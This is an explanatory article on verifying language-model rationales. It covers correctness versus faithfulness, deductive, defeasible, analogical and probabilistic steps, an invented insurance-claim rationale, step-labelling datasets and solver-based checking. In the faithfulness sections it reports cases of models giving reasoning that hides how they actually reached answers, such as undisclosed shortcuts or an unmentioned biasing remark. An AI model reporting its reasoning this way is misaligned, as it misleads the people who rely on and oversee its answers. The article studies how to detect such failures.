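# Verifying language model rationales that mix deductive, defeasible, analogical and probabilistic steps

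## Rationales, steps and the two things to verify

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. When it answers a question, it usually also gives reasons in a series of steps, and the whole explanation is called a *rationale*. A rationale can come before the answer, in which case researchers call it a chain of thought, or after it, as a justification. People read both kinds to decide whether to rely on the answer, now in medicine and law as well as in mathematics.

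Verifying a rationale means checking both whether its written steps are justified and whether they contributed to the model's answer. These are separate questions, because the model may have reached the answer some other way.

In mathematics the first question has a well-understood form, because nearly every step is a deduction and a machine can check it. Arguments elsewhere mix more kinds of step. Advice on an insurance claim might take a rule from a contract, a cause from a tradesman's report, a likelihood from past claims and a precedent from an earlier payment, and each supports the conclusion in a different way.

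### Rationales and steps

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of ways to score model reasoning, divides each case into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. The query is everything the model received, including any documents that came with the question. The trace is the text of the reasoning, which evaluators cut into steps.

A *step* is one claim in the rationale, called the conclusion, together with the premises that support it. A premise can be a line in the query, a piece of general knowledge or the conclusion of an earlier step. In "the shop shuts at six and it is now seven, so the shop is shut", the first two clauses are premises and the last is the conclusion.

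Real rationales do not mark where each step begins and ends. The simplest rules split the text at every sentence or every blank line, but Lee and Hockenmaier point out that layout depends heavily on the examples that trained the model, so the resulting steps can be coarse in one rationale and fine in another. Identifying a step's premises also takes judgement. For steps that follow logically, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) strictly defines the premises as a set of earlier steps that, together with the problem, are enough to derive the conclusion, but would not be enough if any were removed. A conclusion with two independent supports has two such sets, and the criterion alone does not determine which one to use. The paper also distinguishes this kind of dependence, which a reader can work out from the meaning of the steps, from the model's own reliance on its earlier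 text, which is a fact about how the program behaves.

It also matters whether a rationale comes before or after the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text explanations from chains of thought, which are reasoning that precedes the model's prediction. Because a model generates each piece of text only from earlier text, a chain of thought can influence the answer that follows it. A justification written after the answer cannot influence that answer, but it may still accurately report how the answer arose.

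### Four kinds of inference

The conclusion of a *deductive* step must be true if its premises are true, as in "All apples are red and this fruit is an apple, so this fruit is red." The conclusion of a *defeasible* step normally holds, but we may have to withdraw it if we learn more, as in "Tweety is a bird and birds usually fly, so Tweety flies." An *analogical* step applies a conclusion about one case to another because the two are alike in relevant respects, as in "Planets follow elliptical paths under the sun's pull, so comets, which also move under the sun's pull, do too." A *probabilistic* step assigns or revises the probability of a claim, as in "Seven in ten trains on this line run late, so the next train has a 70% chance of being late."

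Surveys of model reasoning often classify it differently. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the source of the apples example, lists deductive, inductive, abductive and analogical reasoning. Induction generalises from observed cases (every swan so far was white, so all swans are white), and abduction infers the most plausible explanation for an observation (the street is wet, so it has rained). Philosophers disagree about how much of this to call defeasible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, recent work tends to reserve the term for inferences from what normally happens, which leaves out analogy, induction and abduction, though the entry calls this exclusion somewhat artificial.

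For checking, the steps in a rationale can be sorted into four kinds: deductive, defeasible, analogical and probabilistic. Analogical and probabilistic steps are kept separate because a checker has to examine a resemblance or a number. Inductive and abductive steps can be grouped with the defeasible ones, since for all of them the checker asks what further information would upset the conclusion. One chain can contain several kinds, as Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024) observe of multi-step inference in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*. Telling the kinds apart in real text is harder than defining them.

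What separates deduction from the other three is *monotonicity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) states the property for a set of premises Σ and a conclusion φ:

If φ follows from Σ, then φ also follows from Σ ∪ Σ′.

Here Σ′ is any further set of premises, and Σ ∪ Σ′ is the union of the two sets. Deduction has this property because it preserves truth. In any situation where all of Σ ∪ Σ′ is true, all of Σ is true, so φ is true as well. Adding premises therefore never invalidates a deduction. Someone who finds a green apple has a reason to give up the premise that all apples are red, but the step from the premises to the conclusion is still valid.

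Tweety's case is different because we withdraw the conclusion that she flies when we learn she is a penguin, even though the premises that she is a bird and that birds usually fly are still true. Analogical and probabilistic conclusions can fail in the same way. If astronomers find a comet moving fast enough to leave the solar system, we can no longer conclude by analogy with the planets that it follows an ellipse, although the planets still do and the comet still moves under the sun's pull. If we hear that the next train is on time, we no longer put its chance of being late at 70%, although seven in ten trains on the line still run late.

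The train example needs a little more care, because the arithmetic inside a probabilistic step is itself deductive. New information undermines the decision to use the calculated figure as the probability for this particular train, but the calculation remains correct.

A checker can tell whether a deduction is valid from its premises and conclusion alone, but checking a defeasible, analogical or probabilistic step also requires considering what the premises leave out.

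### Correctness and faithfulness

A step is *correct* when its premises are acceptable and support its conclusion as strongly as the step claims. Either condition can fail without the other. Lee and Hockenmaier call roughly these conditions "groundedness" and "validity", and illustrate them with the false statement that Einstein died in 1965. If the query gives the year as 1955, the statement contradicts the query. If the earlier steps establish that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the statement is wrongly inferred from correct premises.

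The words "as strongly as the step claims" matter when some steps are not deductions. The step "Most flats in this block have gas, so this one probably does" is correct if the first clause is true and nothing else is known about the flat. The same premise would not be enough if the step said "certainly" instead of "probably". But a verifier should not fault the original step merely because the flat might turn out to be all-electric, since "probably" allows for that.

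A rationale is *faithful* when it reports the considerations and inferences that produced the model's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but does not reflect how the program reached it. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. A careful reader can often assess a rationale's correctness from the text and the file, but its faithfulness depends on how the program reached its answer. Faithfulness probably comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg urged their colleagues to accept.

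*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a faithful rationale to give a correct causal account, but not to describe every internal calculation. The stated steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on them, and the account must disclose every critical cause. The paper also lists soundness of reasoning as a requirement, but is inconsistent about it. It says that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, and then calls all the requirements jointly necessary. Faithfulness should not require soundness, because if it did, no accurate account of bad reasoning could count as faithful.

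"Faithfulness" also has another meaning, which causes much confusion. Lee and Hockenmaier report that the word most commonly means logical consistency between a text and its query or earlier steps, which is a matter of correctness. In a paper that claims more faithful reasoning, the word may have either meaning.

Neither correctness nor faithfulness guarantees the other. Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. If it writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and the total is 30 cm, and it did compute the answer that way, its rationale is both correct and faithful. If it instead adds only the two legs, answers 17 cm, and writes that a perimeter is the sum of the legs, its rationale is faithful but incorrect, because it accurately reports the wrong rule that the model used.

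A rationale can be correct without being faithful. Barez and colleagues cite a model that added 36 and 59 partly by a stored shortcut for adding something near 36 to something near 60, but then described the schoolroom method of carrying digits. Carrying is a valid method, but the description left out the shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful rationales also occur in leading models without explicit prompting. Barez and colleagues also describe a rationale that is neither correct nor faithful, in which the model gives the third side of a triangle as 16 cm, then adds 13 cm without comment and reaches the right perimeter. The rationale is incorrect because the side is not 16 cm, and unfaithful because it does not show where the 13 came from.

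That triangle is one reason why a right final answer settles neither question. The final answer of 30 cm is correct, but following the steps as written gives 33 cm. A model can also reach a right answer by guessing, which works half the time on a yes-or-no question, or by recall. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, cite a multiple-choice question that asks which fallacy consists in arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. A model that saw the definition in training can pick "appeal to ignorance" without working it out, and the steps it prints may be good, bad or irrelevant.

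Finding that every step and the answer are correct does not help show that a rationale is faithful. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a fully consistent chain looks the same whether the model worked through it or fitted it to an answer afterwards.

Outside deduction, a wrong answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning was faulty. When steps correctly give their conclusions a 90% chance, one in ten of those conclusions will still be false, even though nothing is wrong with the steps. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use answer keys at all, because one should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones.

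### An invented insurance claim

The following example is invented, figures included. An insurer asks a model whether to pay for water damage in a customer's home. The file holds the policy, a plumber's report, a damp reading, some statistics on past leaks and the record of an earlier payment. The model advises the insurer to pay and gives these steps:

- S1: The policy covers sudden leaks from fixtures, excludes gradual seepage, and requires a claim within 30 days of finding the damage.
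- S2 (deductive): The customer found the damage on 3 March and claimed on 28 March, so the claim is in time.
- S3 (defeasible): The plumber says that the pipe burst suddenly, so it did.
- S4 (probabilistic): Of past leaks, 60% were sudden. This damp reading occurs in 80% of sudden leaks and 20% of gradual ones. So the leak is about 86% likely to have been sudden.
- S5 (analogical): The insurer paid for a burst washing-machine hose, so a burst pipe counts as a fixture too.
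- S6 (deductive): The leak was sudden, covered and in time, so the insurer should pay.

S1 reports what the policy says, so we can check it by reading the policy. The figure in S4 is easiest to see with 100 past leaks, of which 60 were sudden and 40 were gradual. This reading occurred in 48 of the sudden leaks and 8 of the gradual ones, so 48 of the 56 leaks with this reading, or about 86%, were sudden.

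A proof checker is a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from stated premises by the rules of logic. If someone translated the claims into a formal language, it could check whether S2 and S6 follow. For S2, it would need the two dates and the 30-day limit to confirm that 25 days is within the limit. For S6, it would need the three facts and the rule that the insurer pays when a leak is sudden, covered and in time. A checker that handles arithmetic could also confirm the division in S4.

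However, the proof checker's approval of S6 would be conditional on two claims. The claim that the leak was sudden comes from S3, with support from S4, and the claim that the policy covers this pipe depends on S5. The checker takes both as given, so it would pass S6 even if the pipe had been dripping for a year. It cannot determine whether the plumber's word is good enough, whether past leaks are a fair guide to this one, or whether a hose on an appliance resembles a pipe in a wall in the respect that matters to the policy. S6 also treats "sudden" as a plain fact, although S4 gives it a probability of 86%.

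Suppose a photograph shows an old brown stain beneath the pipe. The photograph doesn't affect S2, but it casts doubt on S3, even though the plumber did say exactly what the model reported.

Checking the six steps also wouldn't show why the model advised payment. Suppose the request had opened with a remark from the claims manager that this claim looked fine to him, and that the remark would have led the model to advise payment whatever the plumber had written. Each step would be as correct or incorrect as before, but the rationale would be unfaithful because it doesn't mention the remark.

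## Sorting steps by the kind of inference they make

If a checker treats S3 in the insurance example as a deduction, it has to reject the step, because the plumber's report of a sudden burst could be wrong and so does not guarantee the conclusion. If it treats S3 as defeasible, it can accept the step because plumbers are normally right about pipes they have inspected, though it may have to withdraw that acceptance if someone produces the photograph of the old stain.

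Abduction, such as inferring rain from a wet street, behaves the same way, and something other than rain may have wet the street. Its form is "if A, then B; B; so A". In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) accept this form for reaching a plausible hypothesis, but call it a fallacy if it is taken for a deduction.

### Why the kind comes first

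The argument for sorting steps before testing them runs as follows:

1. To judge a step, a checker compares the support that the premises give with the support that the step claims.
2. Different kinds of step claim different support, so the same premises can be enough for a default and too little for a deduction.
3. The premises and the conclusion often leave open which kind of support the step claims.
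4. So a checker often cannot judge a step until it has settled the step's kind.

Premise 1 restates what correctness means, and S3 illustrates premises 2 and 3. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposed standard format for recording machine reasoning, states the conclusion as a rule: "a claim must be typed before it is tested".

The rule is slightly stronger than the argument supports, because a checker could run every test on a step and decide afterwards which result counts. But this makes it easy to keep the most favourable result. Suppose the customer had claimed on 7 April, 35 days after finding the damage. S2 would then fail as arithmetic, but it might still pass as a default, on the grounds that people who claim after about a month are normally in time.

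One objection is that many steps do not belong to a single kind. Chang and Chang consider the argument that schools should fund music programmes to raise maths scores, because pupils who take music lessons score higher. They split it into three claims and judge each separately. The statistical claim, that these pupils score higher, is provisionally acceptable if the data support it. The causal claim, that lessons would raise scores, needs evidence such as random assignment, which the argument lacks. The practical claim, that schools should pay, fails because it rests on the causal one. Splitting works here because one sentence contained several claims. It does not help with S3, which has one premise and one conclusion but can still be read in more than one way.

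The other objection is that the classifier is usually a language model too, and makes mistakes. If it labels a default as a deduction, even a flawless proof check will reject a good step, and if it labels a deduction as a default, a bad step can be accepted. Chang and Chang accept that a mistyped claim spoils every verdict that follows from it. When the stakes are high and confidence in the type is low, they recommend deferring the verdict or calling in an outside adjudicator.

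Leaving out the classifier would not avoid this problem. Testing every step for validity amounts to labelling them all deductive, which is wrong for S3, S4 and S5 in the insurance rationale. The classifier should therefore be judged by whether it makes fewer mistakes than a single fixed label would.

### What existing labels record and leave out

The most thoroughly measured step labels are also the coarsest. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) built REVEAL, a collection of model rationales with human labels on every step. They represent a rationale as a sequence r = s₁, …, sₙ whose last step contains the answer to a question q. A verifier is a function V(q, r, e) that scores the rationale's correctness from 0 to 1, given outside evidence e.

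Annotators mark whether a step is relevant, then give it a type. An *attribution* step contains knowledge that needs checking against an outside source, a *logical* step draws an inference from earlier steps, and some steps do both. For attribution, annotators compare the step with Wikipedia passages and record full support, partial support, contradiction or no support. For logic, they record whether the step follows from the earlier ones. If a step comes after a logical error, its logical correctness is undefined.

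When a step is of both types, they judge its logic and its facts separately, assuming each time that the other is right. They do the same across steps, so a conclusion that follows from an earlier wrong figure still counts as logically correct.

The main set has 704 questions and 1,002 rationales written by three models, with 3,360 steps in total. It leaves out the 18% of rationales that contained a step on which fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label. Even trained annotators found the task hard. Their agreement was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

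Jacovi and colleagues then tested automatic verifiers, scoring them by macro-F1. For each label, this measure combines the share of a verifier's uses of the label that are right with the share of true cases it finds, then averages over the labels. A small classifier trained to detect whether one text supports another did best at deciding whether a passage supported a step, with 88.4 out of 100, and worst at logic, with 47.3. PaLM-2-L, a large Google model, scored 85.9 on support and 77.6 on logic. These results are good evidence for sending different steps to different checkers.

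Sorting the steps by type was harder, and no model scored as high as 65. These scores probably understate how well the models did, because the label for steps of both types counted for a third of the score but applied to only 1% of the steps. A classifier that was almost perfect on the other two labels but never recognised a step of both types would score only about 67.

Jacovi and colleagues also compared two ways of judging a whole rationale. The model either gave a single verdict or assessed each step's relevance, type, support and logic, with the rationale failing if any step did. The step-by-step method scored higher for all four models tested, by 14.5 points for PaLM-2-L and 36.3 for GPT-3. This is some evidence for sorting steps by type, but the gain may come entirely from judging each step separately.

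The verifiers date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the distinction is still in use. *SAFE* (2026) instructs its verifier to check attribution steps against a passage and logical steps for a valid calculation, comparison or inference. According to *GRACE* (2026), a newer collection of labelled steps, REVEAL has two weaknesses: it does not record what sort of error a step contains, and its evidence comes from a search made after the model had answered.

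Newer verifiers also do much better on some kinds of reasoning than on others. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), a study of whether statements follow from clinical texts, verifier accuracy was 98–100% for reasoning about causes but 20–60% for reasoning that combines several facts. The study counted a verifier as right if it accepted the reasoning behind a right answer or rejected the reasoning behind a wrong one. As the perimeter example showed, bad reasoning can end in a right answer, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well the verifiers judged the reasoning itself.

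For mixed rationales, REVEAL's main omission is the strength of the inference. S2 and S5 both contain a logical part, but S2 counts days while S5 relies on a resemblance between a hose and a pipe. The annotators had to decide whether a step "can be logically inferred" from what came before, and S5 would pass or fail depending on how strictly they read that phrase.

TRACE makes much finer distinctions. Chang and Chang list ten families of reasoning, each with typical wording, a standard of proof and a common failure. Four of them match the kinds of step used here:

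| Kind | Typical wording | Standard | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | "must", "cannot", "all" | Valid form and true premises | Invalid form or a false premise |
| Defeasible | "normally", "unless", "as a rule" | Answers to the standard objections | An ignored exception |
| Analogical | "like", "just as", a precedent | Matching relations, no relevant difference | Surface similarity |
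| Probabilistic | "likely", "odds" | Coherent, well-calibrated probabilities | Overconfidence |

The other six are inductive, abductive, causal, practical, legal or moral, and dialectical reasoning. A program would recognise the family from the wording and then apply the matching standard. In the insurance rationale, it would identify S4 by the word "likely" and might identify S5 by the mention of the earlier payment, but the only clue in S3 is the word "so".

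Chang and Chang describe TRACE as a design proposal without a performance result. Their worked examples are illustrations, and they don't measure how reliably a model can sort claims into the ten families. They say the design fails if the program's types agree too little with people's, because the later checks would then test the wrong things. The design also gives each separated claim one family and a confidence score, which can hide a tie between two families.

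Argumentation theory makes a simpler distinction between *strict* rules, which hold without exception, and *defeasible* rules, which normally hold but allow exceptions. Formal systems such as ASPIC+ build arguments from both. Each label applies to a single rule, so a step that uses several rules can mix the two kinds.

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) gives two examples that show why this sorting matters. Birds fly, penguins don't, and all penguins are birds, so if Tweety is a penguin, we should conclude that she doesn't fly. The rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds because it is more specific. Now suppose that adults are employed, college students are not, and college students are adults. The conclusion that Sam, a college student, is not employed looks much the same but is less secure, because "college students are adults"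 is only generally true, whereas "all penguins are birds" has no exceptions.

Dividing rules into strict and defeasible leaves out how strong a defeasible rule is. It also labels a resemblance, a statistic and a rule of thumb all as defeasible, although a checker has to examine each differently.

### How models confuse defaults with deductions

Kirkpatrick and Sterken mainly wanted to find out whether language models can reason with defaults at all. They tested 28 models on 20 patterns of inference built from *generics*, sentences such as "Birds fly" that remain true despite exceptions. Each pattern had 20 examples, and matching versions used invented words such as "zarpies" so that models could not rely on knowledge of real animals. The main scores cover the 15 patterns on which experts largely agree, where guessing would score 50%.

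When the models had to answer only yes or no, the best scores were 96.5% for Claude 3 Opus, 96.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93.5% for an early GPT-4. Asking for a chain of thought first usually lowered accuracy. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75%, the average drop was 11 percentage points. GPT-4 lost 12.6 points and one Llama 2 model lost 41.5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed and both versions of GPT-4o improved. All of these models are old now, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken left newer reasoning models for later work, so the scores do not describe current systems, but the kinds of mistake are still worth knowing.

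In the part of the study most relevant to verification, models were asked about the same inference in three ways. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across all 28 models, with bird examples to illustrate each pattern.

| Inference | "Birds fly": can we defeasibly infer it? (yes) | "Birds fly": does it deductively follow? (no) | "All birds fly": does it deductively follow? (yes) |
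|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird, so she flies | 80.5 | 25.1 | 74.8 |
| Tweety doesn't fly, so she isn't a bird | 80.3 | 34.5 | 69.3 |
| Tweety is a bird and a sparrow, so she flies | 75.8 | 31.2 | 67.7 |

In the first row, the models usually accepted the default, but about three times in four they also called it a deduction. Models that accepted the default more often also tended to call it a deduction more often. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that models either miss the difference between the two questions or read "birds fly" as "all birds fly". They add that a tendency to answer yes could explain some of the results, and the averages alone cannot rule that out.

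To see why reasoning aloud did harm, Kirkpatrick and Sterken read wrong answers from three models and sorted the errors into four groups:

- The model treats a generic as a universal statement, so any exception counts as a counterexample.
- It demands a deduction, or misunderstands what "defeasible" means.
- It lets frequencies decide a case in which the generic was enough.
- Its steps hang together but its final answer conflicts with them.

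In an example of the second error, the premises are that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Henry and Frank are hummingbirds, that Frank doesn't drink nectar and that Henry is quick. We can defeasibly infer that Henry drinks nectar, because Frank being an exception is no reason to think Henry is one. Asked whether the inference holds, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote that Henry likely does drink nectar, then that Frank's case made the inference defeasible, "meaning it could be false", and answered no. A verifier that reasoned this way would reject every good default inference because its conclusion could be false.

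The study's example of the first error is odd because GPT-4's final answer is right, so checking only final answers would miss the error. The question was whether, if snerfs are happy and quandles are not, we can infer that snerfs who are quandles are happy. GPT-4 read both generics as statements about all snerfs and all quandles, found a contradiction and answered no. The study's key also gives no, but because the two defaults conflict and neither overrides the other.

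These experiments tested models as reasoners, but a model that judges whether a step follows must answer much the same question, and the wording of that question matters. For one pattern, the models' answers under "defeasibly infer" and "defeasibly conclude" had a correlation of 0.99, but replacing "defeasibly infer" with "is it reasonable to conclude" lowered the correlation to 0.54. A prompt that asks only whether a step is "valid" or "reasonable" therefore leaves the judge to choose the standard, and different judges may choose different ones.

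### Hard cases

The step "Of past leaks with this damp reading, 86% were sudden; therefore this leak was sudden" is best labelled probabilistic, because its premise is a frequency. The word "therefore" often introduces a deduction, but it only indicates that a conclusion follows from something. Chang and Chang use it only to detect that a passage contains reasoning, and rely on other words to identify the kind. The step is faulty because its conclusion ignores the 14% of leaks that were not sudden. Adding "probably" to the conclusion repairs it. The checker should record that it added the word, so that the model is not credited with a qualification it did not write.

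People make this mistake too. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues sorted claims and their evidence by the reasoning needed to connect them, and annotators who labelled the same examples agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.56 and 0.75 depending on the source of the claims. One of their examples of deduction concludes that a town was "like warzone" from a report that schools had locked down and residents had been told to stay inside. A chemical leak could have led to the same orders, so this is not strictly a deduction, but they define deduction loosely, as drawing a conclusion directly from evidence.

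The tested models misjudged 10–20% of the "deductive" cases on average and 32–49% of the abductive ones. That gap may reflect how directly the evidence bears on the claim as much as any difference between deduction and abduction.

The opposite trap is "probably" in front of a real deduction. Suppose a clerk is 90% sure that the insurer received the claim on 28 March, and the model writes that the claim was probably in time. A classifier that goes by the wording would call this probabilistic and might look for statistics on late claims. None are needed. If the claim arrived on 28 March, it was certainly in time, and the only doubt is about the date. In general, when A entails B,

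P(B) ≥ P(A),

because B is true in every case in which A is true. The claim is therefore at least 90% likely to have been in time, and possibly more, since it would also have been in time if it had arrived on the 27th.

To tell the two uses of "probably" apart, the checker can treat the premises as certain and see whether the conclusion still needs the word. The clerk's conclusion does not, so the step is deductive and the checker should turn to the evidence for the date. In the earlier example of the block where most flats have gas, the conclusion still needs "probably" even if we are certain about the other flats, because the inference itself is uncertain.

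That test confirms that S3 is not a deduction, but not whether it is defeasible or probabilistic. If it is defeasible, we accept the plumber's word unless something counts against it, such as a sign that he never saw the pipe. If it is probabilistic, we need to know how often plumbers are right. Suppose they report a sudden burst in 90% of sudden leaks and 30% of gradual ones. For the 60 sudden and 40 gradual leaks behind S4, that gives 54 correct reports of a sudden burst and 12 mistaken ones. The leak is then about 82% likely to have been sudden, so the unqualified "so it did" in S3 is too strong.

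Philosophers have not settled whether these two readings are really different, and a classifier cannot be expected to settle it from the word "so". We could also describe S3 as choosing the best explanation for what the plumber said. Floridi and colleagues report that some philosophers regard this choice as an informal estimate of which explanation is most probable, while others, notably Igor Douven, think a good explanation deserves more confidence than the probabilities alone would give it.

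The choice of label affects what the insurer does when the photograph turns up. If S3 is treated as defeasible, the old stain may be reason enough to withdraw it, whereas if S3 is treated as probabilistic, the stain lowers the 82% by an amount that depends on how often such stains appear under pipes that burst suddenly. The file has no figures on plumbers' accuracy or on stains, so defeasible is the more practical label, with a note that S3 could also be read as probabilistic.

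## Checking deductive steps by calculation and proof

S2 and S6 in the insurance rationale are deductions, and so is the arithmetic in S4. A program can do most of the checking of such steps, and its result does not depend on how persuasively they are worded.

A deductive step is *valid* if no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. If the leak had been gradual, S6 would still be valid but not sound. Correctness, as defined earlier, is slightly easier to meet than soundness, because it requires only that the premises be acceptable on the evidence, and acceptable premises can be false. The programs described below test only validity.

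### Testing a step by denying its conclusion

The usual test has four stages:

1. Take a single step, with only the premises it cites.
2. Translate the premises and the conclusion into formulas.
3. Negate the conclusion.
4. Ask a solver whether the premises and the negated conclusion can all be true together.

A solver is a program that works out whether some situation makes every formula in a set true. If none does, the set is *unsatisfiable*. For a set of premises Φ and a conclusion q, the test relies on this fact:

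Φ entails q exactly when Φ ∪ {¬q} is unsatisfiable.

The sign ¬ means "not". This restates the definition of validity in a form that a program can work with. The step is valid if the solver finds the set unsatisfiable and invalid if it finds the set satisfiable. When the step is invalid, the solver can usually supply a *counterexample*, a situation where the premises hold and the conclusion fails. The solver may also run out of time, leaving the step without a verdict.

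For S2, let f be the day the customer found the damage and c the day of the claim, both counted from the start of March. The premises are:

f = 3, c = 28, and InTime if and only if c − f ≤ 30.

The solver adds ¬InTime to the premises. Since 28 − 3 is 25, which is within the limit, the third premise makes InTime true, so the set is unsatisfiable and S2 is valid. If the customer had claimed on 7 April, c would be 38 and the difference 35. InTime would be false, ¬InTime would be consistent with the premises, and the step would fail.

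S6 has the premises Sudden, Covered and InTime and the conclusion Pay. As the model wrote it, the step fails, because nothing stops the first three from being true while Pay is false. The solver needs the rule that connects them:

(Sudden ∧ Covered ∧ InTime) → Pay

Here ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". With the rule included, ¬Pay would require at least one of the three facts to be false, but the premises make all three true, so S6 passes. A rule added this way is a bridging premise, and the solver cannot check whether the policy contains it.

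### Taking steps one at a time

Natural Program, published by Ling and colleagues in 2023, was an early method for checking steps separately. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as prompting a model to write its reasoning as deductive steps and verify them against the problem's premises. The method used a language model as the verifier instead of a solver, so the verifier could overlook an error just as the model that wrote the steps had. Later systems still check steps separately, but leave as much of the checking as they can to programs with fixed rules.

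Checking each step against only the premises it cites matters even with a perfect solver. Suppose S6 had cited only the suddenness of the leak and the date of the claim. A solver with access to the whole file would find the statement about coverage and prove the conclusion anyway, even though the premises the model cited are not enough to prove it.

Checking each step separately also makes failures easier to interpret. Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProofGap* that when a check on a whole proof fails, the argument may contain an error, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may be too weak to find a proof that exists. They split textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 tasks, each consisting of one goal and the facts available at that point in the solution. Those facts include earlier conclusions, proved or not, so a pass for one step is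 no evidence that earlier steps are correct.

### Why an unproved step may still be right

Every task in ProofGap comes with a proof that Lean, a widely used proof checker, has accepted. Xie and colleagues tried an automatic solver and then an AI agent on the same tasks in a simpler notation of their own, and the two together proved only 29.6% of them. A verifier that treated every failed proof attempt as a mistake would have wrongly rejected about 70% of these steps.

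Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, therefore omit unproved steps without counting them as wrong. Their method is for problems that give some premises P and a hypothesis h, and ask whether h is true, false or uncertain. A language model first writes a proof tree, which is a list of steps that each cite premises or earlier steps, and gives its own answer. The method then translates each step separately into first-order logic, a formal language with "all" and "some", and passes it to an automatic prover called Prover9. If step dᵢ cites the supports Aᵢ, the steps that survive are

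D⁺ = {dᵢ : Aᵢ ⊢ dᵢ},

where Aᵢ ⊢ dᵢ means that the prover derived dᵢ from Aᵢ.

The last stage, called repair, runs only if the model answered "uncertain". The prover tries to derive h from P ∪ D⁺, and if that fails it tries ¬h. A proof of h changes the answer to "true" and a proof of ¬h changes it to "false".

One test problem shows why the prover helps. The premises state that Bob is cold and red, that cold people are smart, that smart people are furry, that furry red people are big, that big people are kind, and that kind, big people are not green. The task is to judge the statement "Bob is green". The model Grok 4.3 correctly derived that Bob is smart, then stopped and answered "uncertain" because it found no connection between Bob and being green. The prover derived the remaining steps and changed the answer to "false".

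Canoğlu and Qara tested their method on 817 problems from four collections, using five models. On the two harder collections, the best competing method was Logic-LM, which translates the whole problem at once and gives it to a solver. On FOLIO, a set of problems written by experts, their method averaged 88.4% accuracy and Logic-LM 83.1%. On ProverQA, which needs six to nine steps per problem, the averages were 78.8% and 73.9%. Both leads are statistically significant when averaged over the five models, but only one of the ten comparisons for individual models is significant. On the two easier collections, translating the whole problem worked about as well as checking steps.

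Repair changed 378 answers. It corrected 326, turned 19 correct answers of "uncertain" into wrong ones, and replaced 33 wrong answers with other wrong answers.

However, most of the improvement did not come from checking the model's steps. Canoğlu and Qara also ran repair with different sets of steps added to the original premises, with these average accuracies:

| Basis for the answer | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter |
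|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer, no repair | 82.3 | 65.0 | 87.4 |
| Repair from the original premises alone | 86.9 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| Repair from the premises and all the model's steps | 85.2 | 77.0 | 93.1 |
| Repair from the premises and the proved steps | 88.4 | 78.8 | 96.8 |

On ProverQA, 12 of the 13.8 points gained came from letting the prover attempt the original problem. In Bob's case, for example, the prover didn't need the model's one step. Checking had a clearer benefit in keeping bad steps out. When repair used every step the model had proposed, it spoiled 89 correct answers, compared with 19 when the steps were checked.

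The model's answer was also more likely to be correct when the prover accepted a larger share of its steps. On FOLIO, 87.4% of answers were correct when every step passed, compared with 78.5% when only some did. But a tree can still stop too early even if every step is proved. On ProverQA, the prover accepted every step in 71% of the trees that wrongly ended in "uncertain", and these trees were only about half as long as those that correctly ended in "true" or "false".

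The rejected steps support the decision to omit them. The prover rejected only 2.8% of steps that applied a single "if A then B" rule, but 21.5% to 28.7% of those that combined several inferences or merely rephrased a premise. A paraphrase that is obvious to a reader can still fail because a prover treats two differently named properties as unrelated unless a premise connects them.

When steps are omitted, the reader can't distinguish an invalid step from a badly translated one, and so never learns from the method that a particular step is wrong. The method would also leave much of a mixed rationale unchecked. It would omit S3 and S5 because they aren't deductions, and Canoğlu and Qara say that arithmetic, which S2 needs, would require another translator and solver.

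### Calculation where possible, a model judge elsewhere

VeryTrace, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, can handle a wider range of steps because it does not try to prove all of them. It converts a rationale into a small formal language with four types of step:

- A COMPUTE step contains an expression that a program can evaluate.
- An ASSUME step takes a premise from the problem.
- A DEDUCE step draws an inference by a named pattern, such as "if A then B; A; so B", or by a catch-all pattern called direct deduction.
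- A CONCLUDE step gives the final answer.

In the insurance rationale, S1 would be an ASSUME step, S2 and S4 would be COMPUTE steps, and S6 would be the CONCLUDE step. S3 and S5 would probably be direct deductions.

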